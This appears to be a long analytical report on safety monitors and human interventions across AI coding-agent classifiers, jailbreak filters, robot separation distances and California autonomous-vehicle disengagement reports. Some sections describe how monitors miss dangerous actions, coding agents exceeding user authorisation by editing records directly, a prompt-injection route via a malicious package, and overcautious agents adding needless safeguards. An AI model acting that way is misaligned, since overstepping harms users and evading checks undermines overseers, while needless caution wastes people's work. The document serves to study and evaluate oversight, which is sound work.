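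The experiment gives weaker support to the strongest form of the alarm-fatigue argument, that people ignore alarms altogether. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still agreed with 93% of its correct alarms. They responded late because they sensibly checked the gauge first. But more than half of their alarms were genuine, whereas the monitor in the earlier dollar example gave about 400 false alarms for every catch. The study had about eight students per group and sessions of under an hour, so it can't show how people behave at that ratio, or after months of alarms at that ratio.

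Both lines of research suggest having people review only the actions a classifier stops, rather than approve every action. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier stops 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones, the rates Anthropic measured for its coding monitor. A person who must approve every action would find a dangerous one in 0.1% of prompts. If they reviewed only what the classifier stopped, about 17% of the cases would be dangerous. Fleck and Mitroff's observers missed 19% of targets at a frequency of 10%, even without a way to correct their answers. None of these studies tested this arrangement on coding agents, and it would not catch the dangerous actions the classifier lets through.

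### How a two-stage classifier trades misses for false alarms

Anthropic's coding monitor runs the same model on the same input in two steps, a fast filter and a slower reasoning step. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic excludes the explanations to prevent the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and the tool output because it may contain hostile text from a web page. Adding both made the classifier worse on Anthropic's test cases. Giving the classifier only the agent's commands produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

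The fast filter answers with a single word, under instructions to block if in doubt, and the reasoning step makes the final decision on whatever it flags. Anthropic measured the results after each step:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

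In this design, reasoning can only release actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch dangerous actions that the filter missed. On the real actions, it cleared about 810 of 850 false alarms, but it also released roughly one in nine of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger, such as a deletion or an overwritten history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history, but the request can be mistaken for permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

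The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. Nine misses in 52 cases gives 17.3%, with a 95% interval (Wilson's method) of about 9% to 30%. The fast filter's 6.6% does not match a whole number of misses in 52 cases, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy, but the figure might be an average over several runs. The interval would be about 2% to 16% with three misses and 3% to 18% with four.

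The overlap between those two intervals does not cast doubt on whether reasoning adds misses, because both steps judged the same 52 cases and the design allows a change in only one direction. The size of the increase is uncertain. It corresponds to five or six of the 52 cases, which is compatible with reasoning adding misses on 4% to 23% of dangerous actions.

That range is wide enough to affect which design costs less. At the invented prices from the threshold example, $5 per false alarm and $20,000 per miss, and with 100 dangerous actions per million, the reasoning step saves about $405,000 in false alarms per million actions and adds about $208,000 in misses, a net saving of about $197,000. It would lose money if it released more than about 20% of dangerous actions, and 52 cases are too few to rule that out.

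The cost of a false alarm matters just as much. A false alarm usually takes a single retry, and if that retry cost only $1, the fast filter alone would be cheaper. But the cost of each false alarm depends on how often they happen. At the fast filter's rate of 8.5%, a session of 200 checked safe actions would have 17 false alarms on average, and about a quarter of such sessions would reach the twenty-block limit at which Anthropic stops the agent (assuming independence). Each false alarm costs little in this design partly because the reasoning step makes them rare.

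Splitting the work also saves computing time. If reasoning takes 20 times as much computation as the fast check (an invented ratio), reasoning about every safe action would take 20 units per action. Running the fast check on every safe action and reasoning only about the 8.5% it flags would take an average of 1 + 0.085 × 20, or 2.7 units. The real saving depends on how much computation the two steps can share, and Anthropic says the second step reads nearly all of its input from a cache.

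The sampling interval doesn't account for how Anthropic found its 52 cases. They exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the ones a classifier finds hardest to detect. The 1,000 synthetic leaks give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7% for the full system, but it applies to attacks that Anthropic generated rather than to mistakes its agents make.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

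In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same product from outside the company and found that it missed 81% of dangerous actions. They wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs: cancelling computing jobs, clearing stored files, deleting branches and restarting services. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact targets, their number or the risk unclear. Each came with a list of what the agent was allowed to change. In one, the agent was allowed to cancel a job whose name ended in "4812-a" but not one ending in "4812-s".

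The agent made 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. The system let 115 of these through, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). This was partly because the classifier skips edits to files inside the project, so it never examined many of the changes. Anthropic exempts these edits because a programmer can review them later. In this test, the files that recorded jobs and stored objects were inside the project, and the agent edited the records directly when it couldn't find the usual command for a task. Going by the published rates, 51 of the 115 misses happened this way. The exemption makes false alarms rarer on long tasks, but in some projects it leaves many unauthorised changes unexamined.

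The classifier examined the other 91 unauthorised actions and let 64 of them (70%) through. This figure is fairer to compare with Anthropic's 17%, and it is still four times as high. Ji and colleagues say the two results do not contradict each other, because the test cases differ so much. Somebody had noticed that Anthropic's 52 actions seemed wrong when they happened or soon afterwards, whereas Ji and colleagues wrote their cases to sit close to the line between authorised and unauthorised, where the difference can be one letter in a name. A classifier that never receives the output of the agent's tools often cannot determine who owns the job. The tested classifier was more likely to stop a sweeping deletion than a precise one aimed at the wrong target, although the mix of tasks accounts for part of that pattern.

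The false alarms in this test are more worrying than the misses. Among the actions it examined, the classifier stopped 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones. A block was therefore almost no evidence of whether the agent had overstepped. The monitor's position on the trade-off curve was close to chance, which changing the threshold cannot fix. When Ji and colleagues changed the setting from development to live production systems, the share of authorised actions blocked rose from 9% to 35%, while the overall miss rate fell only from 88% to 75%.

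These numbers have their own weaknesses. Agents retried some blocked commands, and each retry counted as another false alarm. The study tested one agent model, ran each request once, and used simulated systems. A language model judged which actions were authorised. But it agreed well with a human on a sample of 50, and reversing every disputed label would have changed the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. The results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

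An operator could use either published miss rate to defend almost any threshold. But neither is the miss rate for a particular company's work, which depends on how often its users make vague requests and how much of its important data is in project files. The operator would have to measure that rate on its own cases.

### Giving the monitor more context

If a classifier misses cases because it lacks information, adding information should help more than moving the threshold. A later test for Anthropic offers some evidence of this. Over two weeks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had got past the classifier, along with recommendations. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, whether it holds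 unsaved work, and where different kinds of data may go.

Apollo then ran a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The revised classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks matters most, because Anthropic could have patched the classifier against each shared attack without improving it against any others.

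The newly missed 2% suggests that the added context changed the classifier's judgement, because tightening the threshold alone would not normally make it miss attacks it used to catch. Some of the 2% may be random variation between runs, though. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rates from before and after the change, so part of the improvement may come from the classifier blocking more readily, and the published evidence does not establish a full recalibration.

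Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against current Claude models with the coding monitor switched on. This is little evidence of the monitor's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attempts, or about one in 1,100, succeeded against the same models without it. The 720 attempts were also 72 scenarios run ten times each, which is weaker evidence than 720 different attacks. Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack that the monitor might not stop, in which a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with what looks like an ordinary software package, and the package steals the data.

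### The cost of screening every conversation

Chat services screen text instead of commands, and a false alarm there may end the exchange. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check both user messages and model answers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. However, refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute.

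The 23.7% increase in computing applies to every request, while the added refusals affect only 0.38% of them. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 62, so the extra computing is the larger burden unless an added refusal does as much damage as the computing for 62 ordinary requests. It might easily do that much to a researcher who loses an afternoon, but it would not to somebody who rephrases the question and carries on.

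*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both refusals and computing with a two-stage design similar to the coding monitor's. The first stage screens all traffic with classifiers that use little computing, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth of the computing that a single classifier reading each whole exchange would need.

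These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones. The fortyfold saving is relative to a different classifier that uses more computing than the 2025 system, so it does not mean that computing fell from 23.7% to 0.6%. The apparent seven-eighths fall in refusals is not quite a like-for-like comparison either. The 2025 refusal figure is the difference between a guarded and an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference of about 19 conversations that was not statistically significant.

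### What benchmarks of needless refusal leave out

A sample of ordinary traffic contains few harmless requests that look dangerous, so researchers also write their own. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts, many of which use alarming words innocently, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone.

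Such a benchmark is good for testing whether a model reacts to words or to meaning, and a developer can rerun it after each change. It does not measure the false-alarm rate that users experience, which also depends on how often they send such prompts. Suppose a model refuses 20% of the tricky safe prompts. If prompts like these make up 0.5% of traffic, those refusals would affect 0.1% of all requests. If they make up half of a toxicologist's requests, the same model would refuse one in ten of the toxicologist's requests.

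The score also gives every refusal the same weight, whether the user rephrases in five seconds or abandons a project. The test prompts have to be clearly safe, because otherwise nobody could grade the answers. This excludes dual-use questions in fields such as virology, where the arguments about needless refusal are most serious.

An overcautious agent often completes a task rather than refusing it, but may spend an hour on unnecessary backups, checks and safeguards. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) sets out a way to count these unnecessary actions. It uses the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which allows four responses to a risk: avoid it, transfer it, mitigate it or accept it. The evidence available in a task determines which response is appropriate, and any action that goes further counts as unnecessary. For example, if the files show that a database is a disposable copy, the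 appropriate response is to accept the risk of losing it, so backing it up first would count as unnecessary.

This definition depends on what the agent could have known, not on what turned out to be true, so the driverless taxi's stop for an empty bag might not count as unnecessary. It also covers work that would not appear in a takeover log because no monitor stopped anything. If an operator loosens an external monitor while the agent becomes more cautious on its own, the operator could report fewer takeovers and still lose more time.

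## Robots: experiments and field counts of stops and human help

A robot arm that works beside people often stops when someone comes within a set distance. An operator can set a classifier's threshold anywhere, but this distance has a physical minimum, because the robot must come to rest before the approaching person can reach it.

### The protective separation distance

In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor tracks the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops if that person comes closer than the protective separation distance. ISO's 2025 standard for robot cells incorporates most of an earlier specification for shared workspaces, ISO/TS 15066, and has a mandatory annex on this distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from that specification:

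S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for an arm reaching into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the calculation uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so S_h = 1.6 × (T_r + T_s), where T_r is the reaction time and T_s the stopping time. The German accident insurers' association DGUV applies the same walking speed to newer sensors that monitor a three-dimensional zone.

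The worked example uses the settings for a mid-sized arm from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026): a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s², and 0.25 metres to cover C and both measurement errors. The robot speeds and the slower reaction time are invented.

| Robot speed and reaction time | Person walks | Robot before braking | Robot while braking | Margin | Total |
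|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s, 0.15 s | 0.88 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 1 m/s, 0.35 s | 1.20 m | 0.35 m | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 2.00 m |
| 2 m/s, 0.15 s | 1.52 m | 0.30 m | 0.80 m | 0.25 m | 2.87 m |
| 2 m/s, 0.35 s | 1.84 m | 0.70 m | 0.80 m | 0.25 m | 3.59 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of sensor delay adds 26 centimetres to the distance at the lower speed and 36 at the higher one. Doubling the robot's speed nearly doubles the distance, and if the stop zone is a circle, its area almost quadruples. A faster robot therefore stops for more passers-by, although it finishes each movement sooner.

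The person's walking accounts for more than half of every total, so the result depends heavily on how fast the engineer assumes people walk. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates a distance of only 0.35 metres for a small arm moving at 0.3 m/s. It assumes that people approach at 0.8 m/s, because the workspace is small. At the usual 1.6 m/s, the distance would be 0.53 metres. The slower speed may be reasonable for somebody sitting at a bench, but assuming it makes the monitor less strict, as moving a classifier's threshold would.

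A humanoid robot's stopping time is uncertain because the robot has to keep its balance while it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore uses the longest stopping time measured and describes the resulting distance as a worst-case bound rather than a certified value. The robot can also walk towards a person, which adds to the closing speed.

Himmelsbach and colleagues propose shortening the distance only where no person is at risk. Ordinary scanners can't tell a worker from a driverless cart, so the robot stops for both. Thermal cameras on the arm could detect a person up to four metres away, which would let the robot use a shorter distance for carts. This would improve the monitor rather than loosen it, provided the cameras rarely mistake a person for a cart.

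### What stops cost in cycle time

Kim and colleagues compared how much time different monitors would add to production by their motor-soldering robot. They recorded laser scans and robot movements while the robot made ten motors with workers nearby, then replayed the recording under each monitor and added up the lost time. Stopping whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of the table would have lengthened production by 23%, compared with a robot that never slowed or stopped. A zone that grew and shrank with the robot's speed would have added 11%. The monitor the company used, a neural network that slows the robot to 70% of normal speed in an outer zone and stops it in an inner one, would have added 9%.

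Ten motors take only about half an hour, but the full production run gives a rough check. The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, or one every 172 seconds. That is 8% longer than the 159-second cycle that excludes safety pauses and slowdowns.

The replay counted lost time but not misses, so it can't show whether the monitor that lost less time was as safe. Kim and colleagues describe it as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. They calculate that a collision at 70% speed would stay within their energy limits for a worker's hand, arm or chest, but would be 2.7 times the limit for the face. They consider a blow to the face unlikely because the arms work below head height. Staying within the face limit too would mean slowing to about 43% speed, which would add to the 9%.

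Bajrami and colleagues also replayed recorded movements, but to choose the size of a stop zone. For each candidate zone they counted the stops it would have caused and calculated the highest speed it allowed, then chose the zone with the lowest value of

c_stop × (stop rate) + c_slow × (1 − v / v_nominal).

Here c_stop is the cycle time lost per stop, c_slow is the penalty for running slowly, and v / v_nominal is the permitted speed as a share of normal speed. In one of the two cells, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. With the braking and reaction times from the table above, a cut of that size would lower the permitted speed by about a fifth, from 1.21 to 0.96 m/s, but a slower robot can still produce more if it stops less often.

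Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Few studies in this literature measure changes on working production lines, but confidentiality agreements kept most of the data private, and something else may have changed during the test period. The increase is also well below the gains reported from laboratories. Bajrami and colleagues cite one method that cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone by adjusting the zone continuously.

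Even so, they could not recruit any more test customers. The two participating companies were also reluctant to change a safety setup that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German system integrators in which only 32% thought reassessing a cell already in operation was worthwhile.

This is some evidence against the idea that cost pressure always loosens monitors. If every change needs a formal review, moving a threshold in ten small steps takes ten reviews. The 2025 standard should make unnoticed changes harder still. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), it adds requirements for checksums on safety settings and for protecting those settings against unauthorised changes. But the same reviews also delay justified recalibration,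 so a plant may keep an oversized zone for years.

### Safety filters and runtime assurance

A separation distance guards only against collisions with a person. Runtime assurance applies the same idea to other dangers. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine, and a simple, trusted controller takes over while it can still bring the machine back to safety.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, which has a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. In an aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, for example, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switch as a rule. If the main controller's command would keep the system in the safe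 set at the next step, the command passes unchanged; otherwise the backup's command replaces it. The backup must be able to keep the system safe from anywhere in that set. In the first row of the table, a robot 1.48 metres from an approaching person is at the edge of the safe set.

A switch can be abrupt, so some filters adjust the command gradually instead. A control barrier function h measures the remaining safety margin, and the filter changes the command just enough to satisfy

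dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small. Parma and colleagues define this margin, h, as the smallest predicted distance to the person during an emergency stop, minus 0.25 metres. In their preferred controller, they set γ to 9.65 per second, which lets a margin of 0.5 metres shrink at up to 4.8 m/s and a margin of 0.05 metres at up to 0.48 m/s. With a lower γ of 1 per second, the limits would be 0.5 and 0.05 m/s, and the filter would intervene much earlier.

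They compared three controllers in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, each facing the same recorded human movements:

| | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional monitor, which slows or stops on the path | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier filter, free to leave the path | 994 | 63% | not applicable |
| Barrier filter, which slows down and stays near the path | 789 | 93% | 81% |

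The filter that is free to leave the path completed the most laps, but the one that stays near the path scores highest when laps are multiplied by the share of waypoints reached. It scores 733, compared with 625 for the freer filter and 41 for the conventional monitor. These scores may still overstate useful work, since a robot that misses the point where it should pick something up has wasted the whole lap.

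The size of the gain is doubtful. With the preferred filter, the robot completed 19 times as many laps as with the conventional monitor but moved only about five times as fast on average, and Parma and colleagues do not explain the difference. In their real-world test, the arm was sometimes still moving towards the person when the predicted distance was already below the minimum, because it was braking but could not reverse instantly. They don't report how often this happened. They suggest a larger margin as a remedy, which would reduce the gain in throughput.

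Measuring how often a filter overrides the main controller requires choosing a unit. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of time steps in which an intervention is active, averaged over all runs. It recommends reporting this rate with the success rate and the monitor's specification, because the result depends heavily on the threshold. But a share of time doesn't show how many interruptions occurred. One 60-second stop and sixty one-second stops both take up 1.7% of an hour, but if every restart takes another five seconds, the single stop loses 65 seconds in total and the sixty stops lose six minutes.

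Counting events can overstate how often a filter intervenes. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering, or rapid switching, as a weakness of barrier-function filters, so a single incident could add dozens of events to a log. An operator needs to record both the number and duration of overrides, and to run the same task without the filter to measure how much the filter reduces performance. If people are nearby, that comparison should be done in simulation or replay.

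### One person supervising many robots

When a robot can't continue safely, it often calls a person, whose time limits how many robots can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich introduced a measure called fan-out, which estimates that limit by dividing the average time between a robot's requests for attention by the average time needed to deal with one.

*FleetScape* (2026) applies it to inspection drones, using times from three pilot studies. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. About half of the interactions were take-offs after charging, which took roughly 5 seconds. The rest were either manual control, which took 38 seconds, or route replanning, which took 51. The average interaction therefore took between 22 and 28 seconds, depending on the mix of manual control and replanning, which gives a fan-out of 9 to 12 drones.

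That number is an upper limit, because a supervisor with 12 such drones would have no spare time and requests would queue, as they do for remote staff of driverless vehicles. Fan-out also varies between tasks. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot arm needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds of work on one task and 42 seconds in 1,365 on a harder one, which implies fan-outs of about 118 and 33, respectively. With ten robots, one operator would be busy 8.5% of the time on the easier task and 30.8% on the harder one. These estimates come from a single robot and do not measure how often two robots would need help at the same moment.

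An intervention budget starts instead from how much help people can give. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a robot learning from human corrections calls for help when its situation looks unfamiliar or when a learned estimate of its chance of success is too low. The method sets both thresholds to keep requests close to a chosen budget. This reverses the break-even formula, which fixes the threshold and lets the number of takeovers vary. Suppose the budget allows help at 1% of moments. If dangerous moments rise from 0.5% to 2%, the budget covers at most half of them, however good the estimates are. A fixed budget is useful for planning staff time, but it can make the robot less likely to ask for help in a dangerous moment when conditions get worse.

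Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended the problem to many robots and several supervisors. Their measure, return on human effort, compares how well the fleet performs its tasks with how much human help it uses. They tested ways of allocating people to robots with 100 simulated robots, and with four real arms that pushed blocks while two people supervised them remotely. Their method's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the four alternatives they tested.

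A ratio like this can improve while the work gets worse. A fleet that completes 1,000 deliveries with ten hours of help scores 100 deliveries per hour of help. If the operator cuts help to five hours and the fleet completes only 900, the score rises to 180, although 100 deliveries have failed. If one of those failures injures somebody, the score barely changes unless it includes a large penalty for injury. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses a related measure for exploring robots, the floor area covered per alert, but also reports the total area covered and the time taken to recover. Its method beat simpler rules on all three measures in simulation, so it didn't improve the ratio by covering less area or recovering more slowly.

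Human corrections can also train the robot, so a takeover can have benefits beyond the immediate rescue. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method, Sirius. However, the final rates matter more to an operator than the size of the drop. ARMADA needed more help than Sirius at the start, partly because it rewinds the robot to an earlier position after a failure, so its rate had more room to fall.

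Researchers still measure stops and human help in different units. *UniIntervene++* (2026) counts the steps during which a person controls the robot, so a long rescue counts for more than a short one. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) labels every frame from its 96 robots as controlled by the robot or by a person, but describes storing only successful attempts for training. An intervention rate calculated from that archive would leave out the attempts that failed even with help.

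Robots can also add to the workload they were meant to reduce. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates robots that share corridors, lifts and staff with human porters. Staff spent about 29 minutes a day helping one robot and 96 to 100 minutes helping four, on the study's standardised scale. Help per robot fell slightly with the larger fleet, but every fleet tested had more late deliveries than porters working alone. With two robots, the share of urgent deliveries that were late or incomplete rose by 0.82 percentage points, mainly because robots waited for people and queued. The porters also lost some of their longer breaks between jobs, which a count of robot stops would not include.

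### Counts from working robots

A field count depends on what the company treats as an intervention. *Habilis-β* (2026) gives a usable definition for its one-hour continuous runs. It counts an intervention whenever a cycle exceeds a time limit or an operator ends the run and has to restart it. Without the time limit, the count might miss a robot that fails quietly, but a longer limit produces fewer interventions from the same robot.

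Kim and colleagues describe a run on a real production line in enough detail to reconstruct a count of interventions, although the company that built the robot also owned the factory and did the counting. People repaired two badly inserted cables, which took about 47 seconds each and added 0.5% to production time. Kim and colleagues leave three other stoppages out of the run's 5 hours and 10 minutes: one jammed solder feeder and two occasions when an operator forgot to load cables. Including them makes five unplanned interventions, or roughly one an hour. The three stoppages would add nearly 2% to production time at the recovery times Kim and colleagues list for such faults, which are 310 seconds for a jam and 16 for missing cables. The true loss may have been larger, because the robot had no detector for missing cables at the time.

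None of the five was a safety stop. Safety stops happened repeatedly as workers came to load and unload the cell, and they appear only in the slower average cycle time. They took up more time than the repairs, so a full measure needs to include both.

The humanoid-robot company Figure has published less about a much longer deployment. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* covers 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the robots loaded sheet metal onto a welding fixture. Figure reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts loaded. It defines an intervention as any time a person must pause or reset the robot, and its goal is zero per shift, but it doesn't report how many occurred. It says the forearm was the most common hardware failure but gives no failure rate.

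The intervention rate can't be calculated from the published totals, and could have been one per shift or ten. At three parts per cycle, the robots completed about 30,000 cycles, or about 125 shifts of 240 cycles if the operating hours came from ten-hour shifts. Figure's separate accuracy target, more than 99% of cycles with all three parts loaded correctly, would allow about two failed cycles in such a shift. A worker who straightened a misplaced part without pausing the robot might not count as an intervention, so a shift could meet the goal of zero interventions and still need human help.

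Ulrich Wieland, head of production control and logistics at the BMW plant, called the pilot successful in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, and the plant is moving on to the next model, Figure 03. The decision to continue suggests that the amount of human help was tolerable, but a company may also accept giving a lot of help during a pilot if it expects later models to need less.

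Warehouse and delivery robots also depend on human help. Hoque and colleagues named Amazon, Nimble and Plus One among the companies whose robots call remote people when they are at risk or stuck. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that scores delivery robots by their economic cost, uses industry figures for how often robots need repair. Repair rates can help in budgeting for maintenance, but they are a poor substitute for intervention rates because they leave out help that involves no repair, such as a remote worker freeing a robot from a kerb in 20 seconds.

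## What California's disengagement reports measured, and why they ended

Unlike Figure, which could keep its intervention count private, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their disengagements every year from 2014, along with the miles their cars had driven in autonomous mode. When the 2019 data came out, Claims Journal described them as the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. But the state had standardized the reporting form more than the events companies recorded on it, and it dropped the reports in April 2026.

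### What a company had to file

Every manufacturer with a permit to test on public roads had to report disengagements, whether or not a driver sat in the car. Each report covered December through November and was due on 1 January. A company's first report could cover nearly two years, because it ran from the day the permit was issued to the end of the following year's cycle.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), had one row for each disengagement. The company entered the date, the vehicle, the type of road, a description of the cause, and whether the driving system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. The company also listed each vehicle's monthly autonomous miles. It did not have to record how long the interruption lasted or what would probably have happened without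 the disengagement, so the form gave no direct way to distinguish false alarms from takeovers that prevented harm.

According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the reporting requirement did not cover driving on private roads, in other states, or in simulation, or systems below SAE Level 3. It also did not cover disengagements in commercial service, which runs under a separate deployment permit.

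*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode either because "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or because safe operation required the test driver to switch the system off and take immediate manual control. For a car without a driver, the second reason was that the deactivation was needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

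Both grounds depend on choices the company makes. The number of failures a car detects depends on how many self-checks its engineers have written. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the consultant Brad Templeton points out that modern software runs such checks constantly and usually handles a failed one without incident. He adds that a cautious team will make a test car disengage anyway. Adding a self-check can therefore raise a company's disengagement count without making its car any worse.

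"Required" is just as open to interpretation. If a driver takes the wheel before a construction zone because of company policy, but the car might have coped on its own, companies could reasonably disagree about whether to log the event.

Every row also counted equally in the total, even when the disengagement itself caused the danger. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The shutdown was in effect a false alarm. Federal investigators found that a diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

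### How Apple's rate changed with its definition

Apple's first report covered April 2017 to November 2018, and the company changed what it counted partway through. Its drivers had orders to take over whenever the car met something beyond its proven abilities, such as a construction zone or an approaching emergency vehicle. The software also handed back control whenever it found an error. Apple reported all of these events until June 2018. From July it reported only what it called "Important Disengagements", which might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. AppleInsider gives the counts from Apple's letter to the DMV:

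| Period | Autonomous miles | Events reported | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 (40,198 by drivers, 36,359 by software) | 0.32 |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |

The second rate is about 6,200 times better than the first. Nearly all of the difference must come from the change in definition, because no car improves several thousandfold between June and July. Some of it may be real, since Apple's cars covered more than twice the distance in a third of the time, and the company had probably also changed where or how it tested. Nobody outside Apple can tell how much the definition contributed, because the company published no full count for the later period and no "important" count for the earlier one.

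Neither count clearly followed the rule. Apple called its earlier reporting over-inclusive, and takeovers that drivers made purely as a matter of policy may fall outside the second ground. The later count looks too narrow, because the first ground covers any detected failure of the technology, whether or not it could have led to harm. In a 2017 statement quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple had already objected that the reporting requirements did not give the public transparent and intuitive safety data.

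The switch made comparisons between years unreliable. Apple's widely quoted rate for 2018, one disengagement every 1.1 miles, mixes months of full counting with months of selective counting. The months of full counting alone give about three events per mile, although MacRumors presented the 1.1-mile figure as the rate with the full data included.

In 2019 Apple reported 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles, or one every 118 miles (VentureBeat), and in 2020 it reported one every 145 miles. The 2019 rate was 17 times worse than in late 2018, when Apple reported one every 2,005 miles. Fortune (2021) instead compared the 2019 and 2020 figures with the 2018 rate of about one per mile, which makes them look like a huge improvement. The comparison with late 2018 is fairer if Apple kept reporting only important disengagements, as it had told the DMV it expected to, although the cars may have been doing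 quite different work by 2019.

### The published figures

Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, led the early rankings. The 2018 counts below come from Techwire, and Waymo's 2018 mileage comes from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, by Hawkins, gives the 2019 mileages and Cruise's 2019 count. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, which uses DMV data. Each reporting year ends in November.

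| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo 2018 | 1,255,997 | 114 | 11,018 |
| Waymo 2019 | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| Waymo 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Cruise 2018 | 447,621 | 86 | 5,205 |
| Cruise 2019 | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |
| Zoox 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

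Some of these rates are less precise than they look because they are based on few disengagements. Zoox's 20 disengagements are compatible with a true rate of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, assuming the events were independent. Tesla's 2019 report is the extreme case, since it covers one 12-mile trip with no disengagements, which is too little driving to give a meaningful rate.

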